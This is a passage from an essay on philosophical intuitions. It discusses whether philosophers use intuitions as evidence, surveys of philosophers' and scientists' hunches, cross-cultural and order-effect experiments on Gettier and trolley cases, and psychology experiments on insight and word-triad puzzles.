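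Andow describes a stronger move, which he calls *assumption footstamping*. A philosopher treats a claim as not open to debate in a particular paper or seminar, and makes it clear that people who deny it should argue about it elsewhere. For example, a speaker might say that anyone could deny that pain is bad, but that today's discussion is for people who accept that it is. This goes beyond supposing something for the sake of argument, and it looks very much like treating an intuition as evidence.

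Andow offers another explanation. He imagines a thinker who wants others to understand her ideas but isn't trying to persuade them. She would still need to find claims she shared with her listeners, and might insist on them so that everyone was discussing the same question. So footstamping could just be a way of explaining what a debate is about. Andow argues only that this is possible, and that people who deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence can therefore explain the practice. The explanation works well when a teacher is introducing the problem of free will to a class. It works less well when a philosopher concludes that a rival theory is false because it conflicts with the claim they have insisted on, since they are then using the claim as a premise, even if they are also using it to explain the debate.

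Herok suggests that we can tell whether an author is relying on common ground or on intuition by looking at how opponents respond. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, partly on the premise that nobody has a duty to create happy people for those people's own sake. He says that the premise is widely accepted, but that this is no reason to think it true. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that adding people with good lives is part of our duty. Herok says that if the premise rested on intuition, Tännsjö should have argued that its being intuitive was weak evidence or none, but Tännsjö doesn't argue this.

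But Herok also reports that Tännsjö tries to explain why his conclusion seems false to so many people. This is awkward for Herok, because such an explanation would be one way to show that the intuition is weak evidence.

### The case for intuitions as evidence

Philosophers often try to explain why a false claim seems true, and Climenhaga uses this to defend the usual view that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. If none of them did, a philosopher whose theory had counterintuitive results could ignore the intuitions and just defend the theory. Cappelen responds that explaining away intuitions is a waste of time. He may be right, but then he is criticising something philosophers do, which suggests that some of them treat intuitions as evidence. However, a philosopher might explain away an intuition just to make readers more willing to listen.

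Climenhaga also points out that philosophers tend to believe what they find intuitive. Herok can explain this by saying that philosophers first look for arguments that support intuitive claims, and so find more arguments for those claims than for others.

Climenhaga's third observation is that philosophers are more confident in rejecting a theory when they have several counterexamples of different kinds. If the only evidence were the *fact* that Smith acted wrongly, further counterexamples would seem unnecessary, because a single true counterexample refutes a universal theory. The added confidence makes sense if philosophers think that each verdict might be mistaken. If each of three verdicts has an 80 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Three similar cases would help less, because whatever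 misled people about one might mislead them about all three.

But the calculation would be the same if the verdicts came from arguments that might contain mistakes. So the observation shows that philosophers treat verdicts as fallible, which Cappelen and Herok can accept. To show that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence, Climenhaga needs cases in which nobody has argued for the verdicts.

John Bengson's account of philosophical inquiry explains why such cases should exist. In his account, philosophers first gather data and then develop theories to handle it, so they need a way to get data before they have a theory. Intuition is an obvious candidate, though Cappelen would say that ordinary knowledge can supply the data instead.

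Tobia finds an example in Larry Temkin's argument against *transitivity*, one of the formal principles that Huemer trusts most. On this principle, if one option is better than another, it is also better than anything worse than that other option. Temkin compares pains of different intensity, where 100 is extreme torture and 11 is an uncomfortable limp:

| Option | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
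| A | 100 | 2 days |
| B | 80 | 4 days |
| C | 64 | 8 days |
| ... | ... | ... |
| J | 13.4 | 1,024 days |
| K | 11 | 2,048 days |

Temkin considers a series of options from A, two days of extreme torture, to K, a limp that lasts five and a half years. Each option is about 20 percent less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long. Many people think that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and so on down to K. If transitivity is true, the torture must be better than the limp. But if people had to choose for someone they loved, they would choose the limp.

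None of the judgements seems to follow from a more general principle, and the argument relies heavily on them. Tobia thinks philosophical intuitions are a special kind of assumption. An author invites readers to accept it, it can support a conclusion without further argument, and it isn't purely the product of an inference. On this account, philosophers use intuitions all the time, and we should identify them by their role in an argument rather than by a particular mental state.

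Tobia's view is compatible with much of what Herok says. Herok allows intuitive claims to serve as premises, and denies only that authors cite the claims' intuitiveness as a reason to believe them. Temkin doesn't have to cite it, because readers who share the judgements will accept the premises anyway. But a reader who doesn't share them can fairly ask for further support, and if the only support is that most people find the judgements compelling, that fact becomes part of the argument.

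### What published arguments leave out

A published argument may not show why its author believes the conclusion, or even that they do. Herok collects some examples. William Lycan says he wouldn't bet ten dollars on a doctrine he would "kill and die for" in print. Keith DeRose imagines aliens who will destroy the Earth unless he answers a philosophical question correctly, and says he would be more likely to give the majority's answer than the one he defends in his work. William Lane Craig has published several arguments for the existence of God, but says his belief would not weaken if he became convinced that they were all unsound.

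These cases count against Climenhaga's definition of using something as evidence, which is roughly that learning it would make the person more confident in the conclusion. Craig offers evidence that, by his own account, makes no difference to his confidence. Herok concludes that we should look at what philosophers offer in public and set aside what privately persuades them.

This makes his thesis easier to test but limits what it can show. A philosopher may accept a claim because it seems true, find an argument for it later and publish only the argument. Her paper would then fit Herok's thesis, even though intuition was her main reason for believing the claim. Editing also removes the verdicts she tried and dropped, and any mention of colleagues who didn't share them. Thomson's paper is useful because she left some of this in. To learn this about other philosophers, someone would have to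 read their letters and drafts or ask them.

### Asking philosophers

In 2011 Kuntz and Kuntz published a survey of 282 philosophers from several parts of the world. They found that philosophers distinguish between using intuitions to form a theory and using them to test one. The philosophers didn't agree on what an intuition is, but more of them valued intuitions for discovery than for justification.

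This supports the view that philosophers often treat intuitions as hunches. It doesn't show that philosophers rarely use intuitions as evidence, because someone can think intuitions are more useful for discovery and still rely on them for justification. The survey may also have attracted philosophers with strong opinions about intuition. Respondents meant different things by the word, so two who gave the same answer may have had different practices in mind.

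David Bourget and David Chalmers ran a much larger survey, the 2020 PhilPapers survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (about 23 percent) took part. They asked which philosophical methods are the most useful or important, and respondents could choose more than one. About seven in ten chose conceptual analysis, about half chose intuition-based philosophy, and about a third chose experimental philosophy.

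This need not contradict Cappelen and Herok, who found almost no sign of intuitions serving as evidence in the texts they read. Someone who values "intuition-based philosophy" may simply value arguments about imaginary cases, and Thomson's papers are full of those. Cappelen also replies more generally that people who are good at something can have many false beliefs about how they do it. He already knew that most philosophers thought they relied on intuitions, and he wrote his book to show that they were wrong.

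He has a point, since a survey of what people think they do is not a study of what they do. But surveys can cover a stage of the work that papers leave out, as when philosophers say that intuitions help them form theories. So the texts are better evidence than surveys of the reasons philosophers offer each other, but not of where their ideas come from. Surveys are better evidence of that, though still not very good.

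### Scientists and their hunches

In a survey published in 1931, the chemists Washington Platt and Ross Baker wrote to 1,450 scientists to ask about their hunches. (This Platt is not the author of *Strong Inference*.) They defined a hunch as a unifying or clarifying idea that comes to mind suddenly as a solution to a problem the person is intensely interested in. It typically comes after long study, when the person isn't consciously working on the problem.

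The pharmacologist Otto Loewi described a famous example. He woke one night with an idea for an experiment and scribbled it down, but couldn't read his notes in the morning. The next night the idea came back. He took two frog hearts and stimulated a nerve that slows the heartbeat in one of them. When he moved the salt solution from around that heart to the second, the second slowed too, which showed that the nerve works by releasing a chemical.

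The questionnaire received replies from 232 scientists. *What Is the Hunch?* (Hodson, 1935), an article for a photographers' magazine, reports that 33 percent of them had hunches frequently, 50 percent occasionally and 17 percent never. Hodson, a writer on the occult, took this as a sign that humanity is developing a sixth sense. The figures don't support that, since nothing in them suggests that hunches draw on anything except what scientists already know.

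Only 16 percent of the scientists replied, so the results are weak evidence about scientists in general. About 193 people reported having had a hunch. The true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from about 13 percent, if none of those who didn't reply had ever had one, to about 97 percent, if all of them had. It is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but scientists with hunches to report were probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

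Platt and Baker also asked how often the hunches were right. Only 7 percent of the scientists said always, and the others gave figures from 10 to 90 percent. So even people looking back on their own successes mostly admitted that their hunches could mislead them, which supports treating a hunch as something to check. The range is too wide to give a useful average, and it may partly reflect differences in what people counted as a hunch. A scientist who counts only ideas that arrive with great force will report fewer failures than one who includes every passing suspicion.

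Memory probably made the figures too high. Suppose a chemist has had 100 hunches and 20 were right. She remembers nine in ten successes, because they led to papers, but only three in ten failures. That gives her 18 successes and 24 failures, so she will honestly report that her hunches are right about 43 percent of the time, more than twice the true rate. Hindsight can also change her memories, so that she remembers a vague suspicion as a confident hunch once she knows the idea was right.

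Fifty-three percent of the scientists said they did something deliberate to encourage hunches. Most often they dropped the problem for a while and worked on something else. Others rested completely, exercised or went over the problem just before bed. The survey can't show whether these habits work. People who take breaks will have some of their ideas during breaks, and we don't know how many they would have had if they had kept working on the problem.

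Ference Marton, Peter Fensham and Seth Chaiklin later analysed discussions in which scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1970 and 1986 talked about scientific intuition. Most of the laureates said they believed in it. They described it as a way of finding a path or arriving at an answer without reasoning step by step, and connected it with long and varied experience of their subject.

This fits the psychologists' account, on which a hunch draws on experience that the person can't fully put into words. It is much weaker evidence that following hunches leads to great discoveries. If nine in ten laureates credited their intuition, but nine in ten unsuccessful scientists had also trusted theirs, then trusting intuition wouldn't distinguish the laureates. To find out, someone would have to ask the unsuccessful scientists the same questions, preferably before either group knew how its work would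 turn out.

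## Experiments on whether philosophical intuitions are shared and stable

A false hunch usually does limited harm because someone will check it. If two nurses have opposite feelings about the same baby, a laboratory test will show which nurse is right, and nobody needs to find out how common each feeling is among nurses. Nobody runs a similar test on a starting point, so if it is false, the error spreads to every belief that rests on it. Variation is therefore a more serious problem for starting points. If people's reactions to an imaginary case depend on where they grew up or which case they read first, so will the theories they build on those reactions.

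Philosophers rely heavily on such reactions. In the *method of cases*, they test a general theory against a verdict about a particular real or imagined case. *Intuition* gives an example about explanation. Someone who knows the length of a flagpole's shadow, the height of the sun and the laws of optics can deduce the height of the pole. But the shadow doesn't seem to explain why the pole is that tall, so there must be more to explaining a fact than deducing it from laws and other facts.

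Gettier's case of the ten coins had a much larger effect. Most philosophers who read it accepted his verdict and proposed dozens of new theories of knowledge to fit it. If the verdict had turned out to be peculiar to Western philosophy departments, much of that work would only have described how philosophers there judge such cases.

### A Gettier case in full

The largest surveys have mostly used a different story with the same structure. At ten in the evening, Paul Jones is worried because his wife Mary, who usually gets home by six, hasn't come back and isn't answering her phone. He starts calling hospitals. Someone at University Hospital tells him that a Mary Jones has arrived with serious injuries from a car crash, and he rushes out to drive there. That patient is another woman with the same name. But Paul's wife is in hospital too. She had a heart attack while leaving work, and doctors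 are treating her at Metropolitan Hospital, a few miles away.

Like the man with the coins, Paul has a justified true belief. But most philosophers think he doesn't know that his wife is in hospital, because his evidence was about a stranger and he was right by luck. The judgement that the person in such a case lacks knowledge is called the *Gettier intuition*.

There was always some reason to doubt that this intuition is purely Western. In *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, Jennifer Nagel points out that Indian philosophers such as Dharmottara and Gangesa used cases to study knowledge centuries ago. In one of Dharmottara's cases, from the eighth century, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, hurries to the spot and happens to find real water there under a rock.

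### The Rutgers experiments

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (*Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, 2001) were the first to test whether Gettier intuitions vary between cultures. They gave students at Rutgers University short stories and asked whether the main character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He is unaware that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American.

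Seventeen of 66 students with a Western background (26 percent) said that Bob really knows, compared with 13 of 23 students with an East Asian background (57 percent) and 14 of 23 students whose families came from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh (61 percent).

In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he has no idea that this has happened. Thirty-two percent of the Western students said that he knows the temperature, against 12 percent of the East Asian students. The difference was no longer significant when scientists sent by the elders of the community did the rewiring, or when a meteor changed everyone on an island in the same way. The experimenters suggested that East Asian students cared more about whether a community approved of or shared a way of forming beliefs. But only ten Western students answered the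 island version, so that comparison had little chance of detecting a difference.

They also recruited adults on the streets of New Brunswick by offering McDonald's gift certificates. The participants read about Jim, who believes on good evidence that nicotine without smoking doesn't cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they didn't. Of the 24 participants who had never been to college, 12 said that Jim knows this, compared with 6 of the 35 who had.

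The study best known for finding differences between groups also found broad agreement about a lucky hunch. In one story, Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and he is right about half the time. One time he gets the feeling, and the coin lands heads. In every group, nearly everyone said that he only believed, and did not know, that it would.

The experimenters called their results preliminary. They suggested replying "What do you mean 'we'?" to philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions, in order to shift the burden of proof to those philosophers.

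The evidence was weaker than its later fame suggests. If two of the 23 East Asian students had given the other answer, a majority of them would have agreed with the philosophers. The experimenters also compared several groups on several stories, which made it more likely that some differences would arise by chance. And they didn't include an ordinary case of knowledge for comparison, so it's hard to tell whether students who said that Bob knows were treating his luck as irrelevant or were just more willing to say that people know things.

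The figures spread quickly anyway. *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, presented them as settled, along with some large differences between men and women. In one story, Peter is in the shower when a burglar takes his watch from the table and leaves a cheap one in its place. When asked whether Peter knows there is a watch on the table, 71 percent of women and only 41 percent of men said yes.

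### Larger and more varied samples

Other researchers repeated the car case and did not find the cultural difference. The replication atlas run by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists a 2015 attempt by Kim and Yuan and records the original result as having failed to replicate. John Turri presented one of the 2001 cases to Indian participants in stages instead of all at once, and 85 percent denied that the character had knowledge, though the sample was only 27 people.

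Nearly all the early studies were in English, and most participants lived in English-speaking countries. Machery, Stich and colleagues therefore surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages for *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015). Stich had also helped run the 2001 experiments. The survey used two Gettier cases, including the hospital case, along with an ordinary case of knowledge and a case of false belief.

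They also asked about knowledge in two ways. The plain question was whether the person knows. For the contrast question, they had participants choose between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", because people sometimes say "she knew it" when they only mean that she felt sure. Given this choice, between 65 and 95 percent of participants in each country denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, and the countries did not differ significantly.

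When asked the plain question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied knowledge, far fewer than in most other groups. Machery and colleagues suspect that this is due to the Bengali verb *jáná*, which doesn't always separate knowing from believing. If so, some of the apparent difference in intuitions comes from vocabulary.

The wording of the contrast question may push some people towards the philosophers' answer, that the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge. But it can't explain why participants were much less likely to deny knowledge in the ordinary case of knowledge, where they faced the same choice.

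In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) analysed answers to the hospital case from 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. On the contrast question, 70 to 90 percent denied knowledge at 23 of the sites. These included a sample of the Nasa people of Colombia, about three quarters of whom shared the Gettier intuition. The exception was a sample of only 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

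The plain question again gave mixed results, with no clear geographical or linguistic pattern. Most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that Paul knew. This study had no ordinary case of knowledge, so reassurance about the contrast question has to come from the earlier one.

Men and women gave the same answers, and several smaller studies had already failed to reproduce gender differences like those in the LessWrong post. Personality made some difference, for reasons nobody understands, with conscientious people less likely to share the intuition. If 80 percent of the least conscientious people shared it, the model would predict that about 60 percent of the most conscientious would too.

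### The story matters more than the country

The hospital case is one kind of Gettier case. In another, someone happens to pick out the one real thing among many fakes. For example, Emma admires a diamond in a shop without realising that the other stones in the tray are fakes she couldn't tell from diamonds.

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested three stories of this kind on more than 4,700 people in 19 countries and regions. One was Emma's. In the other two, Gerald sees a real barn among fakes, and Darrel correctly identifies an animal surrounded by others of a nearly identical species. Each story had an ordinary version with no fakes, one in which the person is right by luck, and one in which the person is wrong. The table shows how many participants said the person knew.

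| Story | Ordinary | Lucky | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma | 35% | 18% | 10% |

In all three stories, people were less willing to attribute knowledge to a character who was merely lucky, so the Gettier intuition did appear. Their answers varied greatly from story to story but hardly at all with where they lived. Most people thought that Darrel knew in the lucky version, while most thought that Emma didn't know even in the ordinary one, perhaps because shoppers are wary of jewellers. A philosopher who relied on just one of these stories could easily mistake a reaction to its details for a fact about knowledge.

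These results describe careful readers, because the analysis leaves out nearly half of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, mostly for skipping or failing a question about what had happened in the story.

There may still be cultural differences in finer details. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found that people grant knowledge more readily when a character's evidence was genuine at first, as when Peter put his real watch on the table, than when it only looked genuine all along. The three experiments in Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey's *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* partly supported this pattern, but not all the results fit the same kind of effect in both countries.

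Recent work also suggests that people across cultures may share conflicting intuitions. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) examines whether it is harder to know something when a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers can describe someone who has proofread an essay twice, say, and ask whether that person knows it has no typos, or they can ask how many times the person would have to proofread it before knowing. The study used both kinds of question with 17 populations in 11 countries. Across cultures, the stakes had no detectable effect on people's answers when the story fixed the evidence, but they did have an effect when people had to say how much evidence was needed.

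So a philosopher who asked only the first question could start from the claim that knowledge doesn't depend on the stakes, and one who asked only the second could start from the opposite claim. Both could correctly say that people around the world agreed with them.

### The wider record

The Gettier case could have been unusual for experimental philosophy. To test the field more broadly, Florian Cova and colleagues organised 20 research teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. They reported in 2018 that about 70 percent had replicated, compared with about 36 percent in a similar psychology project a few years earlier. Most of the 40 studies had changed a detail of a story and measured how people's answers changed. The few that had looked for differences between groups of people, or between settings, replicated much less often.

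A well-known example of the first type is Joshua Knobe's study of side effects. The chairman of a company approves a new program to make money and says he doesn't care at all what it does to the environment. If the program harms the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps the environment, most say he did not help it intentionally. In 2024 Alexander Max Bauer and Stephan Kornmesser had master's students in Oldenburg, most of them new to experiments, ask people on campus about a German version of the story. The answers showed the same pattern.

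But a finding can replicate even if the intuition behind it is mistaken. Perhaps people are right that the chairman harms the environment intentionally but doesn't help it intentionally. Or perhaps their wish to blame him distorts their judgement, in which case repeating the experiment will reproduce the distortion. Cova's 70 percent measures how far to trust the experiments, not the intuitions.

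Knobe reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups and situations. Machery and Stich objected that he had chosen his studies selectively. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* reports that they list 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that found demographic differences. Knobe replied that even those studies mostly show robustness, because a difference can be statistically significant without being large.

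He has a point that a statistically significant difference can be small. If 5,000 people in each of two countries answer a question, and 72 percent say yes in one and 69 percent in the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the intuition is about equally common in both. But even if most differences are small, the intuition someone is using may not be one of the stable ones.

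Intuitions about at least one famous case do vary across cultures. Suppose John has heard of Gödel only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but a man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about Gödel or Schmidt? Westerners tend to say Gödel, while East Asians are more likely than Westerners to say Schmidt. Machery and colleagues consider the evidence for this robust. The variation affects a starting point that philosophers have used to argue about how names work in general.

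In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) also distinguishes *priming* effects from *framing* effects. Psychologists once reported that sitting at a dirty desk could change people's moral judgements, but many such priming findings have failed to replicate. Knobe takes this as evidence that judgements don't shift with every small change in the surroundings.

Framing effects, in which a different description of the same choice changes people's answers, have replicated. In the standard example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain option. But if the experimenter describes the first programme instead as one under which 400 people will die, they tend to prefer the gamble.

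Knobe suggests that people's intuitions here are stable but inconsistent. To him, the certain option seems right under the first description, the gamble seems right under the second, and it seems obvious that the description shouldn't matter. He has all three intuitions at once, as people do with a paradox. This seems plausible, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to use one of the intuitions as a premise, because at least one of the three must be false even if all of them are stable.

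### What an answer on a questionnaire expresses

Some philosophers were never worried by the 2001 results. In a passage that Machery and colleagues quote, Ernest Sosa argues that people fill in the details of a story from their own background, so two groups may be answering different questions. For example, one reader of the car case may assume that Jill would only ever buy American cars. Bob's belief is then hardly lucky, and the reader can reasonably say that he knows. Another reader may assume that she could just as easily have bought a Toyota. The two readers may have the same view of knowledge and differ only in what they assume about Jill.

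This objection also applies to agreement. Two people can both answer "only believes" for different reasons, one because Bob was lucky and the other because nobody can be certain what car a friend drives. Experimenters can reduce the problem by asking for reasons and using closely matched versions of a story, as Hall and colleagues did, but a multiple-choice answer still doesn't show why someone chose it.

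The person giving the answer may also not be willing to use it as a starting point. A philosopher who uses a verdict that way has usually held it for years and defended it against objections, while a student in a lecture may think about it for thirty seconds. A comment on *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who joked that experimenters could get better data by giving people some background reading, letting them discuss the questions in small groups several times a week, and having them write something and commenting on it, with grading optional.

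Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had expected this reply. They conceded that their results didn't rule out agreement after long discussion, but said nobody had shown that discussion would produce it. A little evidence now favours reflection. In the 24-site study, people with full marks on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers had two to three times the odds of sharing the Gettier intuition, compared with those who scored zero. This is only a correlation, and earlier studies of reflection had found no effect.

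If everyone did agree after reflection, their agreement would be very good evidence of what people mean by "know", because the meaning of an ordinary word depends on how people use it. It would be weaker evidence about which beliefs people *ought* to hold, the question Weinberg, Nichols and Stich cared about. Machery and colleagues suggest that the Gettier intuition belongs to a core way of thinking about knowledge that all humans share. If they are right, people may also share its mistakes, and then their agreement is little evidence that this way of thinking is accurate.

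### Are philosophers' own intuitions better?

According to the *expertise defence*, years of practice with imaginary cases make philosophers' intuitions more reliable than other people's. Instability in the intuitions of students and passers-by would then be no reason to distrust those of philosophers. On this view, surveying non-philosophers about imaginary cases is like polling the public to test a theory in physics.

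Order effects provide a good test of whether intuitions are stable. Whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge can't depend on which trolley case someone read first. So if the order changes people's verdicts, some of those verdicts are mistaken, and an experimenter can tell this without knowing which ones. Suppose that 70 percent of philosophers judge the switch and footbridge cases alike when they read them in one order, and 50 percent do in the other order. If the experimenter assigned the order at random, at least a fifth of them would have answered differently had they read the cases the other way round. Differences in language or upbringing can't explain the gap, because random assignment spreads them evenly between the groups.

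In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments. They tested several hundred professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public. The pairs of cases contrasted harming someone as a means with harming them as a side effect, acting with failing to act, and good luck with bad luck in how an action turns out. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups.

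Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked participants about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed. This illustrates the danger of treating intuitions as starting points, because the arbitrary order of the cases altered a verdict about one case, and the change then spread to a principle that someone might use to judge many others.

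In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order, or of framing in a version of the disease problem. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion or that they were experts on those issues.

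These results count heavily against the simplest form of the expertise defence, at least for the moral cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used. Training may still make philosophers better at noticing what a case leaves out, or at working out what follows from a verdict. Some of the order effect may even come from a respectable wish to be consistent, since someone who has just condemned pushing the man may judge flipping the switch more harshly as a result. But the position they end up with still depends on which case came first.

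Training could also bring people's answers closer together without making them more accurate. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich suspected that philosophy courses either teach students the accepted intuitions or weed out those who don't share them. Researchers have since followed 226 philosophy undergraduates, collecting their verdicts after every semester. Some verdicts changed, but only on single cases. A general skill at judging cases should have produced a broader shift, so it seems more likely that the students learned the standard answers to particular examples. Philosophers almost never find out whether their intuitions were right, as people usually do in fields where expert intuition clearly improves.

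A defender can still say that philosophy relies on more than one person's answers to one questionnaire. Philosophers publish their verdicts, critics reply with new cases, and over the years different people encounter the cases in different orders. This could cancel out some of the errors. It would work less well if most philosophers had learned the cases in the same order, and trolley problems are usually presented with the switch case before the footbridge case. Teachers could easily vary the order and see whether their students still reach the same principles.

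## Laboratory experiments on hunches and the feeling of being right

Psychologists who study hunches usually give people puzzles with known answers so that they can compare how right an idea felt with whether it was right. Nobody can make that comparison for verdicts about trolley cases or about whether a lucky true belief counts as knowledge.

### Sensing an answer before finding it

In 1990 the psychologist Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words, or triads, at a time. The words in only one triad had a common associate. For example, *salt*, *deep* and *foam* all go with *sea*, while *dream*, *ball* and *book* have no obvious associate in common. People tried to find the associate, and if they failed, they guessed which triad had one. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016) report in *Intuition and Insight* that these guesses were right more than half the time, which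 is better than chance.

A guess like this is a very simple hunch. The person has some idea where to look but doesn't know what they will find.

In another of Bowers's tasks, people saw up to fifteen clue words one after another, all loosely connected to the same answer. Öllinger and von Müller (2017), in *Search and Coherence-Building in Intuition and Insight Problem Solving*, give a list that begins *times*, *inch*, *deal*, *peg*, *head*, *foot*. The answer is *square*, and people needed up to ten clues to find it. Their guesses tended to get gradually closer to the answer.

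The effect also occurs with pictures. In the three experiments of *Intuition in the context of object perception*, people looked at fragments of line drawings. Even when they could not recognise the object, they did better than chance at telling these fragments from random lines and from fragments of upside-down objects. Turning a drawing upside down does not change the length or spacing of its lines, so people cannot have relied only on its density or complexity.

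Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, used a version of the triad task that makes the size of the effect easy to see. Their 70 participants, half of them hospital patients with depression, saw one triad at a time for a second and a half. They had two seconds to call it coherent or incoherent, then eight seconds to type the fourth word if they could. After setting aside every triad that someone solved, the researchers found that people called 47 to 50 percent of the coherent triads coherent, compared with 28 to 32 percent of the incoherent ones. The two groups did about equally well, although earlier studies had found that depressed people were worse at this.

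People with these rates would be right about 59 percent of the time on an equal mix of coherent and incoherent triads. The likelihood ratio for a feeling that the words belong together is about 1.6 or 1.7. If someone starts out 50 percent confident that a triad is coherent, that feeling should raise their confidence to just over 60 percent, and its absence should lower it to about 42 percent. The feeling is evidence, but much weaker evidence than the imaginary chemist's hunches, which had a ratio of 3.

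How readily people say "coherent" varies between experiments. In a brain-imaging study, *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, people called about 63 percent of the coherent triads coherent when they did not claim to know the fourth word. But they also called nearly half of the incoherent triads coherent, so the 63 percent alone greatly overstates how good their hunches were. When people did claim to know the word, they were wrong almost three times in ten.

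### Spreading activation

Bowers and colleagues explained their results by *spreading activation*, an idea from research on memory. In this theory, memory is a network of linked words, and reading a word slightly activates the related words linked to it. *Salt* activates *pepper*, *wound* and *sea*. *Deep* activates *shallow*, *sleep* and *sea*, and *foam* activates *beer*, *rubber* and *sea*. Only *sea* receives activation from all three clues, so it becomes more active than the other words. The hunch and the answer are two stages of this process. At first, the activation may be too weak to bring *sea* to mind but strong enough to give the person a sense that the clues belong together. If more activation builds up, they think of the word.

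Two recent experiments by Beucler and De Neys (2026), reported in *Intuitive Insight*, support part of this. In each, 100 people solved puzzles by finding a word that forms a compound or phrase with each of three clues. The researchers used a language model to measure how close in meaning each answer was to its clues. *Fire*, for example, is close to *extinguisher*, *truck* and *camp*, while *shower* is further from *baby*, *spring* and *cap*. When people first answered, under time pressure, they were more likely to find the close answers. But closeness was unrelated to how often they began with a wrong answer and found the right one after more thought, which suggests that associations matter most for answers that come quickly.

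Öllinger and von Müller object that with spreading activation alone, ten different clues would activate a great many irrelevant words along with the answer, leaving the person with more candidates than before. They propose that each clue also suppresses words that don't fit it, so the candidates become fewer as clues accumulate.

It is also unclear how weak activation turns into a feeling. One theory is that people read coherent triads slightly more easily, that this ease is mildly pleasant, and that they take the pleasure as a sign of coherence. If so, other sources of pleasure should mislead them. Remmers and colleagues found that their depressed patients called triads of positive words coherent more often than triads of negative ones. But printing the words in higher contrast, which should also make them easier to read, had no detectable effect. Earlier researchers had found one. The theory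 therefore has mixed support, but the result with positive words suggests that a hunch about whether a puzzle has an answer can depend partly on whether its words are pleasant.

### Getting warmer

If activation always built up gradually, people should be able to feel themselves approaching an answer. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate, from cold to warm, how close they felt to a solution as they worked. These ratings predicted success on algebra problems but not on *insight problems*, which people typically cannot solve until they see them differently.

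In one well-known insight problem, people have to join nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square, where it can't be done. Someone who has joined eight dots this way may feel very close to a solution but will have to start again with lines that run past the edge. In a 1986 study, Metcalfe found that wrong answers to insight problems tended to follow a steady rise in warmth, while right answers tended to follow a sudden rise just beforehand.

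Differences in the tasks and instructions may explain why these results seem to conflict with Bowers's. People can find *sea* by following associations they already have, but their existing habits keep them from solving the nine-dot problem. Bowers asked people to choose quickly between two triads, while Metcalfe asked them to monitor their own progress, which may disrupt their thinking. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler and colleagues found that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems and had little effect on more analytical ones.

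Zander and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people can judge their progress in algebra because they can see which steps remain. If so, the warmth ratings on algebra problems reflect ordinary planning, and we can learn little about intuition from them.

*Pathfinding*, a theoretical paper from 2025, questions whether hunches gradually turn into answers. In brain-imaging studies, the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, was active when people judged whether triads were coherent. It was not active in studies where people had to solve similar triads, although one might expect it to be if solving were the last stage of the same process. But different researchers ran these studies with different tasks, so the missing activity is only weak evidence against a gradual process.

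### Answers that arrive suddenly

People sometimes solve a problem with an *aha* experience, in which the answer arrives suddenly, with pleasure and a feeling of certainty. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers people said they had reached by such insight with those they said they had reached by analysis. The problems were word triads, anagrams, rebuses (picture-and-word puzzles) and fragmented drawings. The insight answers were more likely to be correct on all four types, according to *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, found the same when people tried to work out how magic tricks were done.

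*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) reports data from more than 400 people on word triads and two similar puzzles, TriBond and LocBond. The table shows how many of the answers people gave were correct.

| Puzzle | Insight answers | Analytic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word triads | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
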